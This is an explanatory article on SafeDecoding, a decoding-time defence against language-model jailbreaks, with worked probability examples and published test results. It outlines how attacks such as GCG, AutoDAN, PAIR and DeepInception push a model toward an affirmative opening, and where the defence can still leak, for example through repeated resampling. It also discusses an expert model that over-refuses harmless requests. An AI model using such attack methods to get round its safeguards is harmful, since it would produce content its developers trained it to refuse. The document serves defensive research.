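# Defending language models against jailbreaks by contrasting token probabilities during decoding

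## How a jailbreak changes token probabilities

A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some defences screen the prompt, some screen the answer, and some retrain the model. A decoding-time defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters how each next word is picked, so that answers to harmful requests start with a refusal more often. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known example, runs a chat model alongside a more cautious copy of it and uses the difference between their probabilities to correct the first words of the answer. The method is based on an observation about how a successful jailbreak changes those probabilities.

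### From scores to text

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, give the standard definitions. The scores are called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

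$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(s_v)}{\sum_u \exp(s_u)}$$

Here $s_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Decoding is the procedure that uses these probabilities to choose the next token. After that token is added to the text, the model computes new logits, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and must continue "The train leaves at".

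| Token | Logit | Probability | After top-k, k = 3 | After top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 4 | 82.6% | 84.4% | 88.1% |
| six | 2 | 11.2% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| midnight | 1 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 0 |
| dawn | 0 | 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| once | −1 | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it picks "noon" every time. Top-k decoding keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws one at random. Top-p decoding, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach p. In the example, "noon" and "six" together reach 93.8%, so top-p decoding with p = 0.9 drops the other three tokens.

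Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p because the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens in a real vocabulary together carry enough probability to derail a text. A fixed k excludes good candidates where many continuations are plausible, and includes bad ones where only one or two are. Developers often also set a temperature, a number that divides all logits before the softmax. In the example, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "noon" to 55% and raises that of "dawn" from 1.5% to 7.5%.

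None of these settings changes the order of the tokens. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution, and top-k and top-p remove the least likely tokens. A developer who wants a different token to rank first needs another source of information, such as a second distribution.

### Base, original and expert models

Training happens in stages, and each stage produces a model that matters here. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of internet text. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that this text contains a good deal of objectionable material. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When given a question, it may repeat it or add more questions.

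Developers then turn the base model into a chat model. They first fine-tune it on example instructions and answers (supervised fine-tuning), and many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model further using a reward model built from people's preferences. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests with an opening such as "Sorry, I cannot". Some chat models get more of it than others. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, went through both stages, while Vicuna, an open chat model from the same year, had only supervised fine-tuning, on ChatGPT outputs. Xu and colleagues therefore treat Vicuna as weakly aligned and Llama-2-Chat as well aligned.

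The original model is the chat model that a defence protects. The expert model is a safer model whose probabilities are used to correct those of the original. In SafeDecoding, the expert is a copy of the original model, briefly fine-tuned on at most 72 examples of the original model refusing harmful requests.

Like other contrastive decoding methods, SafeDecoding compares two models' token probabilities, but both of its models are chat models. The original model is easily mistaken for a pretrained base model, partly because other methods often use one. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), defines contrastive decoding as a search for the token that maximises a weighted difference between two sets of logits, one from an expert and one from "a weak or base model".

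*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) measured how far chat models depart from their base models. It used greedy decoding to generate a chat model's answers to 1,000 prompts, then checked where the base model ranked the chosen token at each position. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only 5% to 7% of positions showed a large shift. The tokens at those positions were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, list markers and "However", or words used in refusals, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "apolog-". *Nudging* (2024) extended the comparison to larger models, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and found that base and chat models differ more often where the base model is uncertain.

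Refusal depends on few token choices, most of them early in the answer, so a defence could restore it by correcting only a handful of positions. The difference between a chat model and a copy tuned only on refusals should consist mostly of refusal, whereas the difference between a chat model and its base would also include the stylistic changes. This last point is an inference from Lin and colleagues' counts, and they did not test it as a defence.

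### What the attacker maximises

Xu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as an optimisation. Let $x_{1:n-1}$ be the tokens of the prompt, $x_{n:}$ the tokens of the answer, $p_\theta$ the probabilities of the original model and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of answers that serve the attacker. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{x_{1:n-1}} \prod_{i=0}^{|x_{n:}|-1} p_\theta\left(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1}\right) \quad \text{subject to } x_{n:} \in \mathcal{H}$$

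In words: choose the prompt under which the model is most likely to write, token by token, an answer in $\mathcal{H}$.

In practice, attackers target only the opening of the answer. Zou and colleagues choose a short target that affirms the request, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of it, and minimise the negative logarithm of its probability. They leave the rest of the answer open for two reasons. A harmful request has many possible answers, and any particular one may be unlikely for the model being attacked. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted an attack that would work on many. The attack relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun by agreeing. Targeting only the first token was not enough, because a prompt can elicit "Sure" by changing the subject, so the target also restates the request.

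No factor in the product exceeds 1, so a sequence can never be more probable than its least probable token. If a defence cuts "Sure" from 85% to 1% at the first position, every answer that begins with "Sure" has a probability of at most 1%, however probable its later tokens are. But the set $\mathcal{H}$ also contains answers that begin with "Certainly" or "Of course". A defence has to lower the probability of all these openings together, because otherwise the probability removed from one moves to the others.

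Six attacks from 2023 recur in the tests of decoding-time defences. They differ in how they arrive at a prompt:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the attack of Zou and colleagues, uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that, added to the request, makes the affirmative opening likely. It needs access to the model's weights.
- AutoDAN searches with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate prompts; *AutoDAN* (2023) presents it as a way to get prompts that read like ordinary text.
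- PAIR sets one language model to rewrite the request until another complies, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it. It sees only the target's answers, and *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reports successes within several dozen queries, where GCG needs orders of magnitude more.
- DeepInception is a ready-made prompt that places the request inside nested fictional scenes, the device that gives *DeepInception* (2023) its title.
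- SAP30 is a fixed collection of attack prompts from *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models* (2023). People wrote some of the prompts and GPT-3.5 expanded the set from them, according to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025).
- The template attack inserts harmful requests into 77 jailbreak texts that circulated online.

GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR produce new prompts for each model. The other three replay existing text.

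### Refusals that survive the attack

Xu and colleagues examined the next-token probabilities of Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat under several of these attacks. In their example, a GCG prompt against Vicuna-7B, the most likely first token of the reply is "Sure", at about 85%. It is followed by "I" (11%), the first piece of "Certainly" (0.63%), "Sorry" (0.57%), "Of" (as in "Of course", 0.54%), and "As" (as in "As an AI", 0.20%). The attack has made a compliant opening by far the most likely, but refusal openings are still among the top six candidates in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

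The usual decoding rules rarely select tokens that begin a refusal. Greedy decoding always selects "Sure". Top-p decoding with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only "Sure" and "I", rescales their probabilities, and selects "I" about 11.5% of the time. Even if every answer beginning with "I" were a refusal, the attacker would succeed on roughly eight of nine tries and could resend the prompt after a refusal.

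Xu and colleagues count "I" among the safety disclaimers. On a model like Vicuna, it often leads into "I'm sorry", but it can also begin "I can help with that". "Sorry" and "As", the two openings that clearly point to a refusal, have a combined probability of 0.77%. "Sure" is nearly eight times as probable as "I" and about 150 times as probable as "Sorry", so a small adjustment to the probabilities would not change which token greedy decoding picks.

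A defense that chooses among the top few candidate tokens depends on the rank of the refusal token. It can select one ranked sixth but not one ranked six-thousandth. Xu and colleagues write at one point that the probability of a refusal under attack is "non-zero", but this is true of any text because softmax never assigns exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that even absurd continuations get some probability. Xu and colleagues interpret the high rank of refusal tokens under attack as a sign of the model's "inherent awareness" of the attack. A simpler explanation also fits: safety training made refusal openings probable after requests of this kind, and the attack outweighed that training without erasing it.

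This example uses one prompt on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and refusals may not rank as high under attack on current models. Builders would need to measure this on their own model, which requires little more than logging the top ten candidate tokens at the first position of the response for a set of attack prompts.

Newer work does support the related assumption that the opening of a response strongly affects whether the model complies. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) paired harmful requests that a model had refused with jailbroken versions that had worked. The two answers began with the same word in only about 10% of the pairs. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which tested newer open models, found that fewer than 0.6% of answers with refusal markers counted as successful attacks. There are exceptions, including with SafeDecoding,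 where the model first refused and then complied in 31 of 250 responses. A refusal may be less stable when its opening is forced than when the model reaches it unaided, and those 31 cases are consistent with that.

### Why intervene in the decoding

If a successful jailbreak lowers the rank of refusals but leaves them in the list, a defence can work by raising their rank again. SafeDecoding does this for the first few tokens of the answer. It takes each token's probability under the original model and adds a multiple of the difference between the expert's probability and the original's. The correction should be small on ordinary questions, where the two models should largely agree, and it grows on jailbreaks, where the expert gives refusals a higher probability than the original does. The defender needs only an expert that still refuses when the original complies, not a list of known attacks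 or a description of $\mathcal{H}$, which developers generally do not have.

An input filter has to recognise an attack from its text. A perplexity filter, for example, rejects prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, it cut the success rate of GCG, which adds gibberish-like strings to prompts, from 100% to 0%. The success rate of AutoDAN, whose prompts are readable, stayed at 88%, the same as with no defence. A correction at decoding time depends only on how the two models respond to the prompt, not on how the prompt reads.

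Output filters judge the finished answer, so the system has to generate the harmful text before it can withhold it, and the judgement takes additional compute. One such filter, Self-Examination, has the model classify its own answer as harmful or harmless. It lowered the success rate of the DeepInception attack on Vicuna only from 100% to 88%.

Retraining seems to be the closest alternative to SafeDecoding, which already fine-tunes an expert model that could be deployed alone. Xu and colleagues found that the expert alone resisted most attacks, although PAIR still succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 4% under SafeDecoding. But the expert also refused harmless requests, which lowered its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well a model follows instructions, to 3.46 from the original Vicuna's 6.70. SafeDecoding, which uses the expert only for the first two tokens, scored 6.63.

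*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* is a hybrid defence that first classifies the prompt, using "Sure" and "Sorry" as reference tokens. If it flags the prompt, it writes the first one or two tokens of a refusal before the model takes over. This guarantees the opening on every flagged prompt, but a prompt that escapes the classifier gets no protection, which is also the weakness of input filters. A contrast between two models applies its correction, large or small, to every request.

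All of these decoding methods need the model's logits or probabilities at each step, which whoever runs the model has. A customer who receives only the finished text has to rely on filters and prompts instead.

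## Building and running SafeDecoding

To use SafeDecoding, a developer trains the expert model once, then runs it beside the original model for the opening tokens of every answer. Xu and colleagues presented the final version of the method at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in August 2024. Their paper gives enough detail to reproduce nearly all of the method, but it leaves one step of the arithmetic unspecified. That step matters to anyone who draws tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one.

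### Training the expert

Training starts from 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, including fraud, weapons, self-harm and conspiracy theories. Xu and colleagues took the categories from earlier work on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. An earlier version of their paper had 32 requests in 16 categories, and their 2025 poster repeats those figures. The requests are worded differently from those in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests used in the later tests, so that the expert cannot do well just because it has seen the test questions.

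The developer turns the requests into an expert in three steps:

1. The original model answers each request twice. A temperature of 0.7 and top-p sampling at 0.9 make its refusals vary in wording.
2. GPT-4 judges whether each answer explicitly rejects the request, and the developer discards every answer that does not. At most 72 pairs of request and refusal remain.
3. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the original model on these pairs with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a technique that freezes the existing weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them.

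The LoRA matrices have rank 16. Training uses the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻³ and makes two passes through the pairs, one pair at a time, for at most 144 updates. This takes less than a minute for each of the paper's five models, which all have 7 billion parameters. LoRA's scaling factor, also called alpha, is set to 64 and is unrelated to the contrast strength α discussed below.

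Because LoRA does not change the original weights, a server can in principle hold one copy of them and switch on the small matrices when computing the expert's probabilities. The defence then needs little memory beyond what the original model uses.

Xu and colleagues advise against using a public dataset of refusals, although it would save the first two steps. A model fine-tuned on someone else's answers picks up their phrasing as well as their refusals, so its list of likely opening tokens diverges from the original model's. SafeDecoding chooses only among tokens that both models rank highly. If the two lists have little in common, it may have to pick a token that is ungrammatical or makes no sense in context. Xu and colleagues base this argument on work by Lin and colleagues on how fine-tuning shifts token probabilities, and do not test it with a comparison of their own. It is plausible,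 though, because a model trained on its own refusals already uses their phrasing and mainly has to learn when to refuse.

The method assumes that the original model refuses plain harmful requests often enough to supply the examples. Dolphin, an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 that its developer trained to comply, rarely refuses them. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) with an instruction to reject everything, and collected the resulting refusals.

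All 72 training pairs end in a refusal. Because none shows a helpful answer to a harmless request, training does not penalize the expert for refusing everything. This makes the expert easy to train but a poor assistant, and the rest of the method has to compensate for that weakness.

### Finding the candidate tokens

To choose the first token of an answer, SafeDecoding gives the prompt to both models, and each ranks the whole vocabulary by probability. The algorithm takes the k most probable tokens from each ranking and keeps those that appear in both. It starts with a small k and raises it until the two lists share at least c tokens. The shared tokens form the sample space, the set from which the next token must come:

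$$\mathcal{V}^{(c)} = \mathcal{V}^{k} \cap \mathcal{V}'^{k}, \qquad k = \min\{\, j : |\mathcal{V}^{j} \cap \mathcal{V}'^{j}| \ge c \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}^{k}$ is the original model's top k and $\mathcal{V}'^{k}$ the expert's. The default is c = 5.

To illustrate the search with invented numbers, suppose that under some attack the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80, "I" 0.08, "Sorry" 0.04, "As" 0.03 and "The" 0.02. The expert gives the same five tokens 0.05, 0.60, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. Both models give every other token a lower probability than any of these five.

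| k | Original's top k | Expert's top k | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure | I | none |
| 2 | Sure, I | I, Sorry | I |
| 3 | Sure, I, Sorry | I, Sorry, As | I, Sorry |
| 4 | Sure, I, Sorry, As | I, Sorry, As, Sure | I, Sorry, As, Sure |
| 5 | Sure, I, Sorry, As, The | I, Sorry, As, Sure, The | all five |

The search stops at k = 5. One increase in k can add two shared tokens, as it does at k = 4, so the sample space sometimes holds c + 1 tokens. The value of k also varies by position, staying close to c where the models agree but sometimes growing much larger where they disagree. A badly matched expert would let nonsense tokens into the sample space this way.

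Xu and colleagues justify the overlap by arguing that the original model's top tokens tend to give varied, high-quality answers to ordinary requests, while the expert's tend to be safe when the request is malicious. The overlap also limits the expert, because a refusal token that the original model ranks far down never enters the sample space, even if the expert gives it a probability of 90%.

### Reweighting the candidates

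Each token in the sample space gets a new value. With $p$ for the original model's probability and $p'$ for the expert's, it is

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p'(x) - p(x)\bigr)$$

The contrast strength α sets how far the resulting token values move from the original model's probabilities towards the expert's. At α = 0 they equal the original's probabilities, at α = 1 they equal the expert's, and between 0 and 1 they are a weighted average of the two. The default, α = 3, moves them well past the expert's probabilities, so a token that is more likely under the expert than under the original gets a value above both probabilities, and a token that is less likely under the expert gets a value below both.

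In the example, the value for "Sure" is 0.80 + 3 × (0.05 − 0.80) = −1.45, and the value for "I" is 0.08 + 3 × (0.60 − 0.08) = 1.64. Neither is a probability, because any α above 1 can produce values below 0 or above 1. A further step has to turn the values into a distribution. Xu and colleagues write only that they "normalize" the values so that they sum to 1. Dividing each value by the total would do that, but it would leave "Sure" with a negative probability. Two common fixes are setting negative values to zero before dividing (clipping) and applying a softmax to all the values.

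| Token | Original | Expert | Value at α = 3 | After clipping | After softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.45 | 0 | 2.5% |
| I | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.64 | 67.5% | 54.5% |
| Sorry | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| As | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 4.9% | 11.9% |
| The | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 10.5% |

The choice of repair does not affect greedy decoding, because both repairs keep the same token ranked highest, which is "I" in this example. Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main tests, so those results do not depend on the choice.

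Under random sampling, the choice between clipping and softmax matters a good deal, because clipping removes "Sure" altogether while softmax leaves it a chance of about one in 40. An attacker who can resend the same prompt would have about even odds of drawing "Sure" at least once in 28 attempts.

Softmax also distorts answers to ordinary requests. Suppose both models give the best opening token a probability of 90% and four others 2% each. The correction is then zero, so the distribution should stay as it was. Clipping gives the best token about 92% of the probability in the sample space, but softmax gives it only 38%, so the answer would open with one of the four unlikely tokens 62% of the time. This happens because softmax is designed for logits, which can be far apart, while probabilities never differ by more than 1.

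The equation in the paper does not show which repair produced the published sampling results. Readers can check the function that computes the new values in the code Xu and colleagues released. For a new implementation, clipping is safer, and greedy decoding for the protected tokens is a simple alternative.

After choosing a token, the algorithm appends it to the input of both models and repeats the procedure for the next position. In the example, the input is now the prompt followed by "I", and the algorithm chooses between continuations such as "can" and "cannot". Xu and colleagues do this for the first two tokens, a protected window of m = 2. The original model then generates the rest of the answer without the expert.

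### When a refusal wins

Under greedy decoding, the formula reduces to a simple condition. Let $r$ be a token that opens a refusal and $s$ one that opens a compliant answer, both in the sample space. The refusal wins if $P(r) > P(s)$. Writing each value as $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha p'$ and collecting terms gives

$$p'(r) - p'(s) \;>\; \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha}\,\bigl(p(r) - p(s)\bigr)$$

The left side is the expert's margin in favour of refusal, and the bracket on the right is the original model's. Refusal wins when the expert's margin exceeds (α − 1)/α times the original's. During a successful attack, the original model gives compliance a higher probability than refusal, so its margin is negative. For any α above 1, refusal can then win even if the expert's margin is also negative, as long as it is above that threshold.

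In the GCG example from Vicuna, the original model assigned "Sure" a probability of about 85% and "I" about 11%, a lead of 74 percentage points for compliance. The table shows the condition applied to that lead.

| α | (α − 1)/α | What the expert must do for "I" to beat "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | favour "I" by more than 74 points |
| 1 | 0 | favour "I" by any amount |
| 2 | 0.50 | favour "Sure" by less than 37 points |
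| 3 | 0.67 | favour "Sure" by less than 49 points |
| 5 | 0.80 | favour "Sure" by less than 59 points |
| 10 | 0.90 | favour "Sure" by less than 67 points |

At the default setting, an attack can therefore fail even if it works on the expert. Suppose the expert gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and "I" 15%. Run alone with greedy decoding, the expert would pick "Sure" and comply. SafeDecoding gives "Sure" a value of 0.85 + 3 × (0.60 − 0.85) = 0.10 and "I" a value of 0.11 + 3 × (0.15 − 0.11) = 0.23, so it picks "I".

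The same arithmetic can make SafeDecoding refuse harmless requests. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer process contains a violent word but asks for nothing dangerous. Suppose the original model gives "To" a 70% probability as the first token and "I" 5%, while the more cautious expert model gives them 40% and 20%. Both models favor "To", which would begin an answer, but SafeDecoding scores "To" at −0.20 and "I" at 0.50. It therefore starts with "I", which may or may not lead to a refusal.

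Xu and colleagues defend the formula by saying that both models are likely to respond positively to a benign request, so any token in the sample space is suitable. The condition shows that this is not quite enough when α is above 1, because the expert must favour the helpful opening over the refusal nearly as strongly as the original model does. At α = 3, the expert's lead must be at least two thirds of the original's. Otherwise the refusal token scores higher, unless it is missing from the sample space. For ordinary users, then, the overlap between the two models' token lists may matter as much as the formula, because the original model should rank "Sorry" low enough on a clearly harmless question to keep it out of the sample space.

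### Why one model is not enough

The expert resists most attacks when run alone, but it refuses too many harmless requests to be useful. Xu and colleagues tested the Vicuna expert alone against four of the six attacks. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts whose answers contained none of the phrases on a list of refusals. GPT-4 also gave each answer a harmful score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Just-Eval measures the quality of ordinary answers, as MT-Bench does, and its scores run from 1 to 5.

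| Test | Vicuna undefended | Expert alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: ASR (harmful score) | 100% (4.70) | 8% (1.16) | 4% (1.12) |
| AutoDAN | 88% (4.92) | 8% (1.08) | 0% (1.08) |
| PAIR | 88% (4.66) | 18% (1.34) | 4% (1.22) |
| DeepInception | 100% (3.62) | 0% (1.04) | 0% (1.08) |
| MT-Bench | 6.70 | 3.46 | 6.63 |
| Just-Eval, helpfulness | 4.25 | 2.61 | 4.07 |
| Just-Eval, depth | 3.92 | 2.32 | 3.71 |

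On Just-Eval, as on MT-Bench, the expert loses far more of Vicuna's usefulness than SafeDecoding does.

The difference in safety is smaller than the success rates suggest. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each used 50 harmful requests, so the expert's 8% is four answers and its 18% is nine, compared with two for SafeDecoding under PAIR. Some of these answers were probably not very harmful either. Under AutoDAN, the expert's average harmful score was 1.08, the same as SafeDecoding's. Over 50 answers, that is a total of four points above the minimum, so the four "successes" averaged at most 2 on the five-point scale. An off-topic answer with no refusal phrase would fit that pattern. Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone is insufficient against jailbreaks, but their figures are stronger evidence that this kind of fine-tuning makes the model much less useful for harmless requests.

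The condition in the previous section would predict SafeDecoding's lead under PAIR. PAIR writes fluent, plausible prompts, which are the most likely to fool the expert by a small margin, and an α of 3 turns many of these narrow failures into refusals. Xu and colleagues did not publish the token probabilities for these cases, so this explanation is untested.

The MT-Bench result is harder to explain. By the same condition, if the expert ranks a refusal token above a helpful one and the original model ranks them the other way, SafeDecoding follows the expert's ranking, provided both tokens are in the sample space. An expert that refuses so many harmless prompts should therefore lower SafeDecoding's score too. Several things could prevent this. The refusal tokens may fall outside the sample space on ordinary questions. The original model may recover after the second token, for instance by continuing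 "I" with an offer of help. Or the expert may begin many of its poor answers normally and go wrong only later, when SafeDecoding no longer uses it.

How safely a builder can change the settings depends on which of these matters most. Raising c could worsen answers to harmless requests if the sample space matters most, and lengthening the protected window could do so if the handover after two tokens does. Logging the sample space and the chosen token for a few hundred harmless requests would do much to show which it is.

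### Using the expert as a classifier

Xu and colleagues also tried using the expert only to decide whether a prompt is an attack, with the original model answering everything that passes. This avoids the arithmetic on token probabilities, but it did much worse than SafeDecoding. On Vicuna, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with GCG, 70% with AutoDAN, 8% with PAIR and 98% with DeepInception. On Llama-2-Chat, the success rates were 32%, 2%, 18% and 10%, the same as with no defence.

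They give two reasons: some attacks hide their purpose well enough that the expert misjudges them, and the Llama 2 expert often ignored the instruction to classify the prompt and answered it instead. The training explains much of this, because the 72 pairs teach a model to begin its answer with a refusal but never show it how to label a prompt. Under DeepInception, the Vicuna expert refused every time when it answered prompts directly, but stopped almost no attacks when used as a classifier. Its training affected its opening tokens, which SafeDecoding uses directly, but had little effect on its stated verdicts.

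The comparison is not evidence against classifiers in general, because the expert was trained for a different job. A model trained on labelled attacks and harmless prompts would be a fairer test.

### One expert for several models

A company that serves several chat models would normally have to train an expert for each. Xu and colleagues also built a universal expert by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on instruction data collected from several original models. They wanted to expose it to each model's typical phrasing so that its top tokens would overlap with those models' top tokens. They paired it with Vicuna, Llama-2-Chat and Guanaco, another open chat model from 2023.

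| Original model | Expert | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | its own | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Vicuna | universal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-2-Chat | its own | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | universal | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Guanaco | its own | 18% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Guanaco | universal | 20% | 6% | 8% | 6% |

The universal expert did about as well as the individual ones. Xu and colleagues attribute its occasional lead to a larger and more varied training set. But with 50 requests per attack, each answer accounts for two percentage points, and none of the gaps under GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR exceeds two answers. The table therefore supports the claim that the experts are comparable but gives little evidence about which is better.

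All three models also descend from Meta's LLaMA models and split text into the same tokens. SafeDecoding requires shared tokens because it subtracts one model's probability for a token from the other's. Falcon, which has a different vocabulary, appears elsewhere in the paper but not in this test. The results cover only attacks, so they don't show whether a borrowed expert causes more refusals of harmless requests. A borrowed expert also takes more memory, because an expert built on Vicuna cannot share weights with Llama-2-Chat and the server has to hold two full models.

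### Setting α, c and the sampling rule

Xu and colleagues varied the settings one at a time on Vicuna. ASR and harmful scores fell as α, c or m rose, then levelled off. They call the method insensitive to the settings once α is at least 3, c at least 7 and m at least 2. Their default α of 3 and m of 2 are the lowest values in that range, but their default c of 5 is below it, and they do not explain why.

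The effect of α levels off because the condition for a refusal depends on the factor (α − 1)/α. This factor rises from 0 to 0.67 as α goes from 1 to 3, then approaches 1 only as α grows without limit. Few attacks will therefore be refused at α = 5 but not at α = 3. The same holds for harmless requests, so a very large α should add few refusals of either attacks or harmless requests. For a builder whose users complain about refusals, lowering α is the more useful experiment. At α = 2, the helpful opening wins if its lead over the refusal in the expert model is more than half its lead in the original model, compared with two thirds at α = 3.

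Xu and colleagues introduce c to keep responses helpful, since a small sample space leaves few tokens to choose from and makes answers less varied and less useful. Their tests show that c also affects safety, probably because an attack sometimes succeeds against both models. If both rank "Sure" first and c is 1, the search stops with "Sure" as the only candidate, and no value of α can change the outcome. With a larger c, the search continues down the lists and brings in some refusal tokens, one of which the formula can then promote.

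A larger c would also admit refusal tokens on harmless requests, and by the condition above, if the expert gives one a high probability even once, that may be enough to select it. This could be a good reason to keep c at 5. Xu and colleagues report the ablations using ASR and harmful score, neither of which measures refusals of harmless requests. Someone deploying the method should compare c = 5 with c = 7 or more on their own model, counting these refusals as well as successful attacks.

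SafeDecoding works with any of the usual rules for picking a token from the final distribution, including top-k and beam search, which tracks several partial answers at once. When Xu and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling, the ASR rose slightly as p increased. They attribute this to sampling harmful tokens that SafeDecoding had made less likely but not eliminated, and they accept the increase as a tradeoff for more varied answers.

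The size of that loss depends on how negative values are handled. In the worked example, softmax followed by top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps "I", "Sorry", "As" and "The" and drops "Sure", but "Sure" returns once p exceeds about 0.975. With clipping, it cannot return at any p. A compliant token survives clipping at α = 3 only if the expert assigns it more than two thirds of the probability that the original model does, which happens when the attack has largely worked on the expert as well. A developer who wants varied answers can also keep greedy decoding for the two protected tokens and sample from the third onwards, where the original model generates text alone. This slightly reduces variety in how answers open, but it prevents "Sure" from being drawn at random as the first token.

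## Choosing which distributions to contrast

SafeDecoding gets its safer distribution from a copy of the original model tuned on refusals. A developer can instead get one from a different prompt, a small helper model or a model from another family, and can also subtract a deliberately unsafe distribution. These choices determine what the developer has to train and how many models run for each token. The formulas also differ, and the same α can have very different effects from one formula to another.

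### Adding logits or adding probabilities

The idea of correcting one distribution with the difference between two others comes from controlled text generation, where researchers wanted to steer a model's output without retraining it. DExperts, a method from 2021, adds to the original model's logits the difference between an expert trained on acceptable text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text:

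$$z_{\text{new}}(x) = z(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(z^{+}(x) - z^{-}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $z$, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the logits of token $x$ under the original model, the expert and the anti-expert. The method runs three models for every token. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) note in *ROSE Doesn't Do That* that the method's tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

Contrastive decoding (2023) subtracts the logits of a weak "amateur" model, on the assumption that its preferences are mostly noise. The method aims to improve the quality of text rather than its safety. Proxy Tuning (2024) returns to using three models. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as adding the difference between the logits of a small aligned model and those of its unaligned version to the logits of a large unaligned model.

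SafeDecoding applies the same kind of correction to probabilities, and this changes its behaviour. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding a difference of logits multiplies the odds of one token against another. With one expert and the original model as the two sides of the contrast, the odds become

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{original}} \times \left(\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{expert}}}{\text{odds}_{\text{original}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

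Suppose there are only two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". The table uses invented numbers and α = 3, and shows the probability of "Sorry".

| Request | Original | Expert | Adding probabilities | Adding logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that also nearly fools the expert | 1% | 10% | 28% | 93% |
| Attack that the expert recognises | 30% | 60% | 120%, clipped to 100% | 95% |
| Harmless request | 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 99% |

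Adding probabilities favors tokens with a large absolute change in probability, while adding logits favors tokens with a large ratio. The logit version catches the first attack, which the probability version misses. It also refuses the harmless request because the expert is about a hundred times as likely to refuse as the original model, even though both models assign at least 99% probability to answering. An expert tuned only on refusals could easily cause such shifts. A developer who switches versions therefore has to tune α again.

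### One model under two prompts

ROSE, the method of Zhong and colleagues, needs no second model and no training. It runs one model twice for each token, once with an ordinary safety prompt and once with a "reverse" prompt that asks for harmful behaviour, and subtracts the second set of logits from the first:

$$z_{\text{new}}(x) = z_{\text{safe}}(x) - \alpha\, z_{\text{reverse}}(x)$$

This looks different from the DExperts formula, but for any α below 1 it can be rewritten as

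$$z_{\text{new}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\left[z_{\text{safe}}(x) + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\bigl(z_{\text{safe}}(x) - z_{\text{reverse}}(x)\bigr)\right]$$

The default for written answers, α = 0.5, is thus equivalent to a contrast strength of 1 in the DExperts formula, and the 0.7 that Zhong and colleagues use for multiple-choice tests is equivalent to 2.3. At α = 1, the score depends only on the difference between the two distributions and no longer on the model's own ranking. Above 1, the score penalizes tokens for being likely under both prompts, which is consistent with the drop in performance that Zhong and colleagues found at α = 1.1.

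The factor (1 − α) in front of the bracket acts like a temperature. At α = 0.5 it halves all logits, as a temperature of 2 would, and makes random sampling more erratic even where the two prompts give the same predictions. It does not affect greedy decoding, which the published algorithm uses. A developer who wants to sample can cancel the factor by setting the temperature to 1 − α.

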